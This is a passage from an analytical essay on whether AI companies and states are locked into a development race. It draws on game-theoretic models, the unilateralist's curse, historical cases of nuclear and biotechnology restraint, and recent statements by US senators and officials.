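Which of these happens depends on what each company believes about the other. Let *q* be the probability, in A's view, that B paces. A expects 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 3*q* + 1 from pacing and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = *q* + 2 from racing, so pacing is better when *q* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 2*q* + 1 for pacing and 2*q* + 2 for racing, so racing is better by 1 whatever A believes about B.

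Two companies that both want restraint can therefore race because each expects the other to. Each will then see the other racing and conclude that it was right. Higher stakes make this more likely. If A's payoff from pacing alone were −5 instead of 1, A would need to be 87.5% sure that B would pace before doing so itself, even though it would still prefer joint pacing. More competitors also make a race more likely. If one racer is enough to end joint pacing, and each of four rivals is 75% likely to pace independently of the others, the chance that all four will pace is only 32%.

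Commentators often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, but the risk of falling behind is equally consistent with an assurance game, since a company that paces alone gets 1 in both tables. The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?* quotes Tim Higgins of *The Wall Street Journal*, who applied the term to Anthropic's position because a company that slows down alone falls behind OpenAI. Executives' appeals for common rules don't settle which game they are in either, because companies in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint pacing to joint racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would race ahead even if it knew for certain that its rivals were pacing, so any agreement needs penalties. In an assurance game it would pace too, and reliable information about its rivals might be enough.

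For states, the answer depends on what theorists assume governments want. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each of two rival economies a security payoff equal to its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses to improve safety loses ground and gains nothing in return, so both countries cut safety to the minimum. This result follows because the payoff has no term for a disaster that would harm both. The justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a later one. That may describe how some governments think, but it is an assumption about their priorities.

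Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach the opposite conclusion from premises that advocates of racing accept. Advocates say the United States must build superintelligence first because whoever has it will dominate everyone else militarily. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. They add that a system able to defeat a superpower's army would also threaten its builders if they lost control of it, and that whoever commanded it at home could overpower a democracy's checks and balances. A state that wanted above all to survive would therefore prefer joint restraint to a race it might win, and would race only if it expected others to. This is an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma.

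Katzke and Futerman's conclusion holds only for governments that take these risks seriously. A government that thinks loss of control is unlikely, or expects to finish before anyone can interfere, may still prefer to try to win the race. Katzke and Futerman also expect that inspectors can tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. That is doubtful while the companies closest to superintelligence use the same data centres for that work and for training the models they sell.

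Real people may not follow either table. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that players facing a 90% maximum would behave more safely than those facing 60%, but found no difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either.

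Players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had, which is how people would act in an assurance game. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed, so it needs a new test. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind was associated with more unsafe choices when both players had just played safe, but the result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would harm people who took no part in the race.

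### When firms that want only profit would pace

Whoever draws up such a table chooses its payoffs. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead derives them from the size of the danger. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 to a full speed of 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public institutions, rises at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. No disaster can happen while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance.

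The outcome depends on a number called the effective hazard, which summarises how dangerous it is to race onwards from the threshold.

| Effective hazard | What the two firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

The middle range works like an assurance game. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the hazard of 0.9 between the boundaries of 0.5 and 1. One firm has a small lead. If its rival will pace after catching up, the leader does best to slow down and wait. If the rival will race whatever happens, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 by racing at once. The difference is less than 2%, but a firm that cares only about profit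 will still race.

Below the lower boundary, both firms earn more when both race than when both pace, so they would not want an agreement to pace even if someone offered to enforce it. A disaster could still do enormous harm to other people, but the firms count only their own lost profits, so only someone outside the industry has a reason to slow it down.

When the danger is above the upper boundary, the leader gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never stops racing, because a period of safety is worth more to it than its lead. Zuckerberg's claim that any laboratory can pace itself alone would then make commercial sense, but he has not argued that the danger is that high. Nobody knows how to measure the effective hazard of a real AI system, so each executive has to guess, and two who disagree about the danger may also disagree about which game they are playing.

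Fudenberg and Koh found that faster progress in safety, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. Secrecy works against it, because a firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a model can cheat and build up a lead before its rivals react. When progress is hidden in this way and the danger is moderate, pacing lasts only if the delay between building a model and deploying it is short enough. Frontier companies do have such a delay, since they use models internally before releasing them.

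Among other simplifications, the model assumes that the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms spend on safety, and that no third firm can enter. Its main lesson still holds, because one counterexample is enough to show that rivalry and a desire for profit do not by themselves force companies to race.

### Racing to the precipice

In an older model, developers choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

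A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), or full safety if that comes to 1 or more. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each chooses 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity raises safety to 1 and removes the risk. Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

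| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never lowers the risk, because a team that dreads its rivals' success will gamble more to prevent it. Extra teams usually raise the risk too, but they can lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. For example, at µ = 4 and enmity 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

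When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Surprisingly, it would have been more careful if it had not known how close its rival was.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information can make a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that it helps rivals to hold back. The difference comes from what teams can do with the information. In the 2013 model, each team sets its safety level once and the race is over. In the 2026 model, firms watch each other continuously and can speed up if a rival does, which discourages rivals from speeding up in the first place. Publishing capability scores might therefore only help a leader decide how much safety to give up, unless companies have also agreed on how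 to respond when one of them speeds up.

The 2013 model does not explain how such agreements might come about, since its teams cannot make any. It is also better for comparing situations than for estimating risk, because no one knows µ or *e* for OpenAI or Google. Such comparisons are still relevant to how the industry began because, in the model's terms, each company founded out of distrust of another, as OpenAI and Anthropic were, raised *n* and showed that *e* was already high.

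### One optimist is enough

People can cause a bad outcome without being enemies. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider people who all want the common good and disagree only about what would serve it. Each can take some step alone, and each makes honest mistakes in estimating its value. If the step is harmful, most of them may see this, but it still happens if even one of them thinks it is a good idea. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, when many other people could have done so and hadn't.

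If each of *N* people wrongly goes ahead with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 0.1, that chance is about 41% for five people and 65% for ten.

The curse could explain why AI might seem inevitable even if no one is greedy and technology has no logic of its own. It only requires enough people who are able to start building it. The same arithmetic applies when everyone has to cooperate. If a pause works only when all five companies join, and each wrongly refuses with probability 0.1, the pause also fails about 41% of the time.

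The 41% depends on the five people making their mistakes independently. But AI founders have worked together, read the same arguments and hired from the same small group. If the five always made the same mistake at the same time, the figure would fall to 10%, and none of them would object to the mistake. The curse also depends on one person being able to act alone. A founder who needs billions of dollars and scarce chips must first persuade investors and suppliers, who could stop some mistakes but could equally well make them.

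Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. One way to follow it is to imagine being the most optimistic person in the group and ask why everyone else held back. In one version of their model, someone who is the only person able to act should do so if they estimate the action's value to be above zero, but if four people are able to act, each should wait for an estimate one standard deviation above zero. Another way to follow the principle is to let an existing institution decide for everyone.

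Conformity also has drawbacks, because people who ignore a consensus are sometimes right. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) concedes that the historical record does not clearly support its principle, as a forum post called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out. This is a good reason not to conform in every case, but it is less persuasive for steps that nobody could undo, because a society has to survive a failed experiment to learn from it.

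### Testing the replaceability argument

The replaceability argument, which both Altman and Amodei have used, has at least four premises: a rival will build the technology anyway, the rival will be less careful, the new company has a real chance of building it first, and its entry will not make the race more dangerous.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much each premise matters. Suppose a careful founder believes that if she abstains, there is a 0.9 chance that a rival builds superintelligence, and a 0.20 chance that the rival's system, if built, causes a disaster. The total risk is then 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18. If she enters, someone will certainly build superintelligence, and she and the rival are equally likely to be first. Her system would carry a 0.10 risk of disaster, so the total risk is (0.5 × 0.10) + (0.5 × 0.20) = 0.15, which is lower than if she abstains.

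Now suppose that her entry makes both companies hurry, and their risks rise to 0.15 and 0.25. The total risk becomes (0.5 × 0.15) + (0.5 × 0.25) = 0.20, which is worse than if she had stayed out. So her argument can fail even though she is still more careful than her rival, and the rival would probably have gone ahead without her.

The table shows how far each premise can slip, with the other numbers unchanged, before entering stops reducing the risk.

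| Premise | Value in the example | Entering no longer helps if |
|---|---|---|
| A rival builds it anyway | 0.9 | the chance is 0.75 or lower |
| The founder is more careful | risk of 0.10 against 0.20 | her own risk is 0.16 or higher |
| She may well be first | 0.5 | the chance is 0.2 or lower |
| Her entry doesn't heat the race | adds nothing to either risk | it adds 0.03 or more to both |

The last premise has the least room for error, and founders say the least about it. They can cite a rival's plans as evidence that it will build AI, and their own safety research as evidence that they are careful. The effect of their entry is harder to observe, because it consists of how much money other companies raise in response, how early they release models and how many tests they skip. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a third team raises the risk from zero to 33% when there is full enmity,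 µ = 2 and no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities.

Entry could also make the race safer. If the founder's example led her rival to take more care, and lowered its risk from 0.20 to 0.15, the total would fall to 0.125. Amodei claims that his "Race to the Top" has this kind of effect. Until someone measures whether entry makes the race safer or more dangerous overall, the replaceability argument supports neither entering nor staying out.

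The other premises also have problems. Almost every founder believes he is the careful one. If two founders each put their own risk at 0.10 and the other's at 0.20, at least one of them is wrong. The sums also leave out time. A rival who would have built superintelligence anyway might have taken five years longer without a competitor, and safety researchers could have used those years.

Founders tend to treat the 0.9 as fixed. For a single founder it nearly is, since she can't change what her rivals intend. But some of those rivals may be going ahead only because they expect her to, using the same argument with her as the reckless competitor. If enough rivals reason this way, the 0.9 would fall once they could all show one another that they were holding back.

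## What earlier technologies show about who was in control

Before AI companies existed, scientists argued that a rival would build a dangerous technology anyway. Many records of decisions about such technologies are now open, so historians can check what the rival was doing, who could have stopped the work and who tried.

### The atomic bomb after Germany dropped out

The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and Szilard feared that Hitler would get a bomb, so in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge American action.

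*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) dates Germany's decision to give up on building a bomb to June 1942. Hitler's armaments minister and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms factories needed the workers and raw materials. The first chain reaction, in Chicago, came six months later. The Manhattan Project, which took 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year, therefore did most of its work after Germany had given up. The main premise of Szilard's version of the replaceability argument, that Germany was building a bomb, was false from mid-1942.

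Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. If a German monopoly on the bomb would have been 20 times as bad as an unnecessary American programme, and an American bomb would have prevented that harm, the programme was worth starting at any chance of a German bomb above 5%. This reason for it disappeared once the chance fell below 5%. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany had no serious bomb programme, yet almost everyone kept working.

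One physicist, Rotblat, did leave Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory. He wrote in *Rotblat Account*, a memoir first published in 1985, that he had joined to deter Hitler. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to go home and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

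Rotblat also asked other scientists why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether their calculations would prove right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. Escalation of commitment may also have played a part, but people seldom give it as their own reason.

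Conscience may have been only part of the reason Rotblat left. His biographer Andrew Brown argues that the project partly pushed him out, as Wellerstein (2012) reports in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Groves was worried about French scientists who wanted to visit their former chief, a Communist, in liberated Paris. The head of the British mission could reassure Groves by removing everyone who was not British, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship.

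His colleagues may also have known less than he did. Groves's biographer Stan Norris wrote in a comment on Wellerstein's post that Groves tried to limit the news about Germany to keep the scientists working. The security chief at Los Alamos forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Arjun Makhijani, who interviewed veterans of the project, found that officials had discussed Germany as a first target and apparently rejected it by May 1943. The laboratory's historian, David Hawkins, told him that the scientists had not known this. They could have slowed the project by resigning together, but Groves controlled much of the information that might have led them to.

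In July 1945 Szilard tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. Seventy scientists signed his petition, which asked President Truman to make the decision personally and to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender. Secretary of State James Byrnes kept the petition from reaching Truman, according to Belfield. Groves wrote in his memoirs that Truman's decision was "one of noninterference—basically, a decision not to upset the existing plans".

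By Groves's account, Truman went along with the existing plan. But Groves had made the plan and had some reason to play down Truman's part in it. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without his express authority. He could have given that order before Hiroshima, so he had chosen not to interfere.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, told Pillay that many AI leaders now face an "Oppenheimer moment". He meant the scene in the film *Oppenheimer* in which scientists watch the military take their bomb away. The comparison suits AI researchers better than their chief executives. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed a laboratory inside an army project and had no authority over the bomb's use. An AI chief executive has powers more like those of Groves, who decided what the project would do next and what its staff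 could know.

### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Two months later, the US Atomic Energy Commission's committee of scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously recommended against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

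These advisers had better access than Szilard. The government had asked for their opinion, and they objected before the programme had gathered much momentum. But the decision was Truman's, and in January 1950 he announced that the work would continue. In a reply to a reader of his essay, Belfield notes that several leading opponents, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, went on working in the programme after losing the argument. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear analyst who later became a whistleblower, thought that his own father, who designed factories, was the only person who had left over it.

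Unlike Germany in 1944, the Soviet Union was a real rival, and it tested a full hydrogen bomb in 1955. Nobody knows whether it would have refrained from building one if the United States had, because Truman never offered the pledge.

In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design for a hydrogen bomb, and Oppenheimer stopped opposing the programme. He explained why at a 1954 hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." He added that people argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded.

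This is the best-known statement of the idea that people keep developing a technology because its technical appeal draws them in, and it fits the curiosity that Rotblat found at Los Alamos. But Truman had approved the programme a year before the "sweet" design existed, so technical appeal helps explain why the scientists stopped resisting but not why the government went ahead. Oppenheimer was also defending himself against the charge that he had obstructed the bomb, which gave him a reason to stress how readily he dropped his opposition.

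### The missile gap and other mistaken races

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October. In November a panel advising the White House warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead in missiles, a fear that became known as the "missile gap". By the summer of 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred missiles, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1960 or 1961. A force that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

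Ellsberg was then working at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. He wrote in his memoirs that American intelligence found four Soviet missiles in 1961, when the United States had about forty. A revised official estimate that September gave a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, which still put the United States ahead. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages".

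Some American officials had doubted the gap. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), which makes much the same argument as Belfield, says the government sidelined dissent from the Army and Navy. Those two services competed with the Air Force for money, so all three had a financial interest in which estimate prevailed.

The government classified the new estimate above top secret, and according to Belfield the United States did not slow its missile programme after the mistake was found. He thinks the scare brought the build-up forward by about five years, though that figure is a guess. Fear of a gap may have accelerated the programme but did not start it, since his own timeline includes a failed American missile test in June 1957, before the Soviet success.

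A few years earlier, American intelligence had made a similar mistake about aircraft. It estimated that the Soviets had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. In 1956 the Soviets had 30 of these bombers, which could not reach the continental United States.

Ellsberg's memories of RAND help explain how able people came to share such errors. He worked 70-hour weeks in his first summer there and turned down a generous pension plan because he didn't expect to live to collect it. He and his colleagues believed they understood the danger better than the generals, Congress or the president, partly because they read secret reports. Belfield has heard people who work on AI risk say the same about pensions. RAND's analysts were just as sincere as they are, but the analysts' urgency was no evidence that the Soviets were racing. The resemblance doesn't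 show that people who work on AI risk are wrong about AI.

Belfield fears that people who worry about AI will one day back an all-out national project because they wrongly believe a rival has one. He argues that they should check that the race is real, be wary when officials insist on secrecy, and remember that governments need scientists, who can refuse to help.

Several readers objected to Belfield's argument. One said that he was judging with hindsight, since a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it justified the programme. Another pointed out that he had concentrated on cases where people overestimated an enemy, when they also underestimate enemies. American officials had expected the Soviets to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but they built one within about four years of the war's end. Belfield replied that he wanted people to remember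 that mistaken races happen and to check for them, and that he had never claimed they were typical.

Checking a rival's progress is harder for AI than it was for missiles. *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reports AI expert Missy Cummings's warning that a country can easily fake progress in AI and so tempt others to try to copy abilities that don't exist. Belfield suggests watching computing power, government spending, and whether leading researchers suddenly stop publishing.

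In 2022 it was reasonable to ask whether anyone was racing at all. Belfield was thinking of projects that cost about $84 billion a year, or 0.4% of American GDP. By 2025, as Pillay reported, spending on scaling up AI would reach hundreds of billions of dollars in a single year, most of it by companies. A race on this scale is plainly under way, so the remaining question is what each competitor would do if the others held back. Counting data centres cannot answer that directly, but Ellsberg did draw a conclusion about Soviet intentions from the number of missiles. The Soviets could have built many more and had chosen not to, so he began to doubt that they were planning a first strike. Evidence that an AI company or country was leaving usable capacity idle could likewise tell us something about its intentions.

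### Three cases of restraint

In July 1974 a group of American biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. As far as anyone knows, researchers around the world complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments and ruled out a few altogether.

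The scientists who could do the work asked for the delay themselves. There were few of them, public money paid for most of their research, and nobody was yet selling a product made this way. The delay they asked for was also modest. The moratorium lasted about seven months and the field then grew into a large industry, so the moratorium resembles pacing much more than a halt.

The American supersonic airliner had a powerful industry behind it. Boeing was designing the plane, and the government was paying most of the development cost. Opponents complained about the noise, the effect on the atmosphere and the expense. Supporters replied that Europe and the Soviet Union, which had both already flown supersonic airliners, would take the market. Congress stopped the funding anyway in 1971, and Boeing did not continue the project without it.

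The replaceability argument was correct about the supersonic airliner, since rivals did build one. But the United States lost little by giving up its own, because few airlines wanted Concorde and the Soviet plane carried passengers for less than a year.

Biological weapons are the hardest of the three cases to interpret. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States, which already had a nuclear deterrent, would give them up, and his government destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 international treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield says it did so partly because its leaders thought the Americans were ahead and would also cheat. This was another race against a rival that had withdrawn, and the treaty provided no inspectors who could have corrected the mistake.

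The treaty did not stop the Soviet programme, but the American ban survived. Belfield's explanation for the contrast is close to Hughes's idea of technological momentum. The Soviet programme created officials and factories with a stake in its growth, and they lobbied to keep it. In the United States, closing the programme removed the people who would have lobbied to continue it.

### Whether restraint is ordinary

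Grace and Maas argue that cases like these are common. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, objects to the view that technology follows an unavoidable path. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. Countries can coordinate without a treaty. Many avoid human cloning without any explicit agreement, because most scientists and governments disapprove of it.

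Grace also thinks that people treat any economic pressure as irresistible. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. So even strong demand does not by itself ensure that someone will build a technology quickly.

Her examples also show that restraint can be harmful. From the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. So the list supports the claim that societies can slow a technology, but not that they generally choose the right ones to slow.

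Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collected a longer list in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). It includes nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, and an American military programme to develop "machines that think", which lost its funding in the early 1990s. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that governments built and rarely hear of the ones they didn't. When they do hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume it would never have worked.

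Maas is right that the record is incomplete, but many of his examples have more than one explanation. He says that American drivers turned away from electric cars in the early twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring. Weak batteries would explain much of that change. If engineers dropped a project because it was failing, the case doesn't show that a society can give up something that works. Maas concedes that the motives are often hard to separate and that some projects did look too costly or unworkable. He says the main reasons in a few cases seem to have been risk, treaty commitments or public pressure.

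A more recent essay by Maas, *No True Scotland*, examines which societies belong in the record. People who think technology follows one path tend to dismiss premodern examples, arguing that those societies were not truly technological. Maas goes through the usual tests, such as monuments, great art, humane government, survival against enemies and contribution to the industrial revolution, and finds that none clearly separates technological societies from others. For example, historians disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, so they cannot agree which earlier inventions led to it.

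He also describes wooden towers, taller than almost anything in Rome, that the Kushan people built near modern Peshawar in the second century. Lightning burned them down, and little trace of them remains. A survey based on what survives therefore makes past technology look more uniform than it was. Maas would count every society's experience as evidence, then decide how much weight to give each case.

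This rule prevents a determinist from discarding every awkward case, but Maas doesn't say how to set the weights, and the answer depends on them. Many of the premodern examples also resemble the bicycle, because people solved a problem differently without refusing a technology they could have had. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner, whom Maas quotes, thought that technical change became more predictable once capitalism guided it. If he was right, the recent cases should get more weight.

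### How far the cases carry over to AI

Belfield picked races based on a mistake, and Grace and Maas looked for cases of restraint. Someone who wanted to prove that people never stop a technology could list just as many cases. Nobody has a full count of the technologies that people seriously considered, so the share they held back is unknown.

Commercial incentives were also weaker in most of the cases of restraint. Biological weapons had no mass market, and the supersonic airliner needed public money. Anthropic depends on sales of its newest models. Nuclear power and genetically modified food are closer comparisons, because both were profitable and met resistance, but some countries carried on with them while others held back. If only some countries restrained AI, the work might just move elsewhere.

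Nuclear weapons programmes were easier to detect than biological ones. Satellites could photograph missile sites and instruments could detect nuclear tests, but a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant. AI falls somewhere between, because giant data centres are hard to hide but better algorithms and internal use of a finished model are much harder to observe.

Sceptics add that restraint is often temporary. The DNA moratorium ended within a year, and regulators eventually allowed the vaccine trials. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban on superintelligence, but a weak one to pacing development, because the biologists used their delay to write safety rules.

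The table compares conditions in the main cases with those in frontier AI.

| Condition | Where people held back | Where the work went on | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | Distant or doubtful | Military advantage within a few years | Large revenue already |
| Who could end it | One government, or a small profession | One government | Each company for itself; governments for all companies in their country |
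| Rivals | Real for the airliner, uncertain for biological weapons | Imagined for the atomic bomb after 1942, exaggerated for missiles, real for the hydrogen bomb | Real, with unclear intentions |
| Debate | Mostly public | Mostly secret | Public warnings, secret models |
| Substitutes | Ordinary jets, nuclear weapons | None that officials accepted | Weaker or narrower AI, for some uses |

Maas lists three features that seem to have helped one country or group hold back alone: a long and uncertain development path with nothing to sell along the way, a single institution in charge, and public dislike of the technology. He thinks these are weaker or absent for AI. The nuclear cases complicate the second feature, because Groves's project also had a single institution in charge, which made dissent easier to contain. Central control makes it possible to stop a project, but the people in charge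 must also want to stop it.

Half a dozen cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially since several of the conditions occurred together. All the work that continued was military, so secrecy, fear of an enemy and expected advantage are hard to separate. The cases do show that people sometimes decline a technology that rivals are pursuing. They also undermine the idea that no one could have stopped the programmes that went ahead, since Truman could have halted either bomb in his own country. They provide much less evidence about stopping a technology everywhere, because only the DNA moratorium and the biological weapons treaty attempted that, and only the moratorium held.

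## What government officials say and do

Truman could have halted American work on either bomb, and a president could in principle halt American work on frontier AI. Whether officials steer AI depends partly on whether they think they can and partly on whether they want to.

### What senators and witnesses took for granted

A Senate subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, including Altman and Amodei. She labelled short passages by the view of AI they expressed and grouped the labels into themes. Industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies serve the nation's values by building it. Senators took up these beliefs.

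Senators repeated some claims more firmly than witnesses had made them. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that current systems could not do so. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses".

Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said the AI genie was "already out of the bottle" because anyone could read the algorithms and send the software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Altman described two ways forward: giving society time to adjust to AI as it arrived, or building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach objects that the technology arrives under both options, though she concedes that Altman never called it inevitable. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared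 AI to a gold rush with few law enforcers around.

Leach thinks Blumenthal reached this conclusion through the logic of inevitability. But Blumenthal may only have been predicting what companies and Congress would do. The lack of law enforcers in a gold rush is a reason to appoint some, and Blumenthal was one of the few people in the country with the power to propose that. Dally's point is true of published algorithms but not of an unreleased model, which sits on its developer's computers.

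The study shows that these beliefs were present but not how common they were, because Leach gives examples rather than counts. She also gives the number of participants as 21 in one place and 16 in another. Not every witness thought a pause was hopeless. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers who testified, had signed the 2023 letter asking for one.

Leach also finds a contradiction in the industry's testimony, because its witnesses called AI unstoppable but also so fragile that strict rules would stall it. Both claims can be true if AI is bound to arrive somewhere, but not necessarily in America first. The inevitability claim is then mostly about China, and American officials used it that way in 2026.

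### The White House's reasons

On 14 September 2026, President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slower pace, giving several reasons besides his own intelligence. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'*, he called warnings that AI would destroy humanity a hoax and said that China would gain from American restrictions. He also said "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" and predicted that AI and data centres could do more for the economy than oil, gold or the internet had.

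Trump claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and had used it to stop Amodei from doing bad things. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* said it was unclear which rules he meant. His claim still describes a choice not to slow AI down rather than a lack of power to do so.

His argument about China is weaker than it sounds. He said that the United States was ahead of every other country "by a lot", and a country with a long lead can slow down for a while without losing it. He also wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which assumes that the winner will be able to control what it has built, while Amodei warned that the winner might not be able to.

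Vice President JD Vance accepted that there were risks but thought the companies should deal with them. In an interview reported in The Tribune's *Don't build "Frankenstein" and then ask for government regulation*, he told developers who thought they were building Frankenstein to stop. If it was too late for that, he said, they should build defences and share them. He complained that Anthropic's newest models could be used for hacking while companies that wanted defensive tools could not get them.

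Vance said everyone he knew considered Amodei earnest and not out for regulatory capture, but he objected to the remedy. *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea* (Arvinte, 2026) reports that he told the *New York Post* he would oppose rules that shielded AI companies from antitrust law or let them act like a cartel. He saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life, and worried more about surveillance and inequality. So when he said "If you're building Frankenstein, stop", he was advising people whose fears he did not share. *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) calls his position a "half-skeptical act". Vance told an interviewer in The Blaze's *JD Vance to Steve Deace* (2026) that the solution was to hold technology companies accountable, but he proposed no new way to do so.

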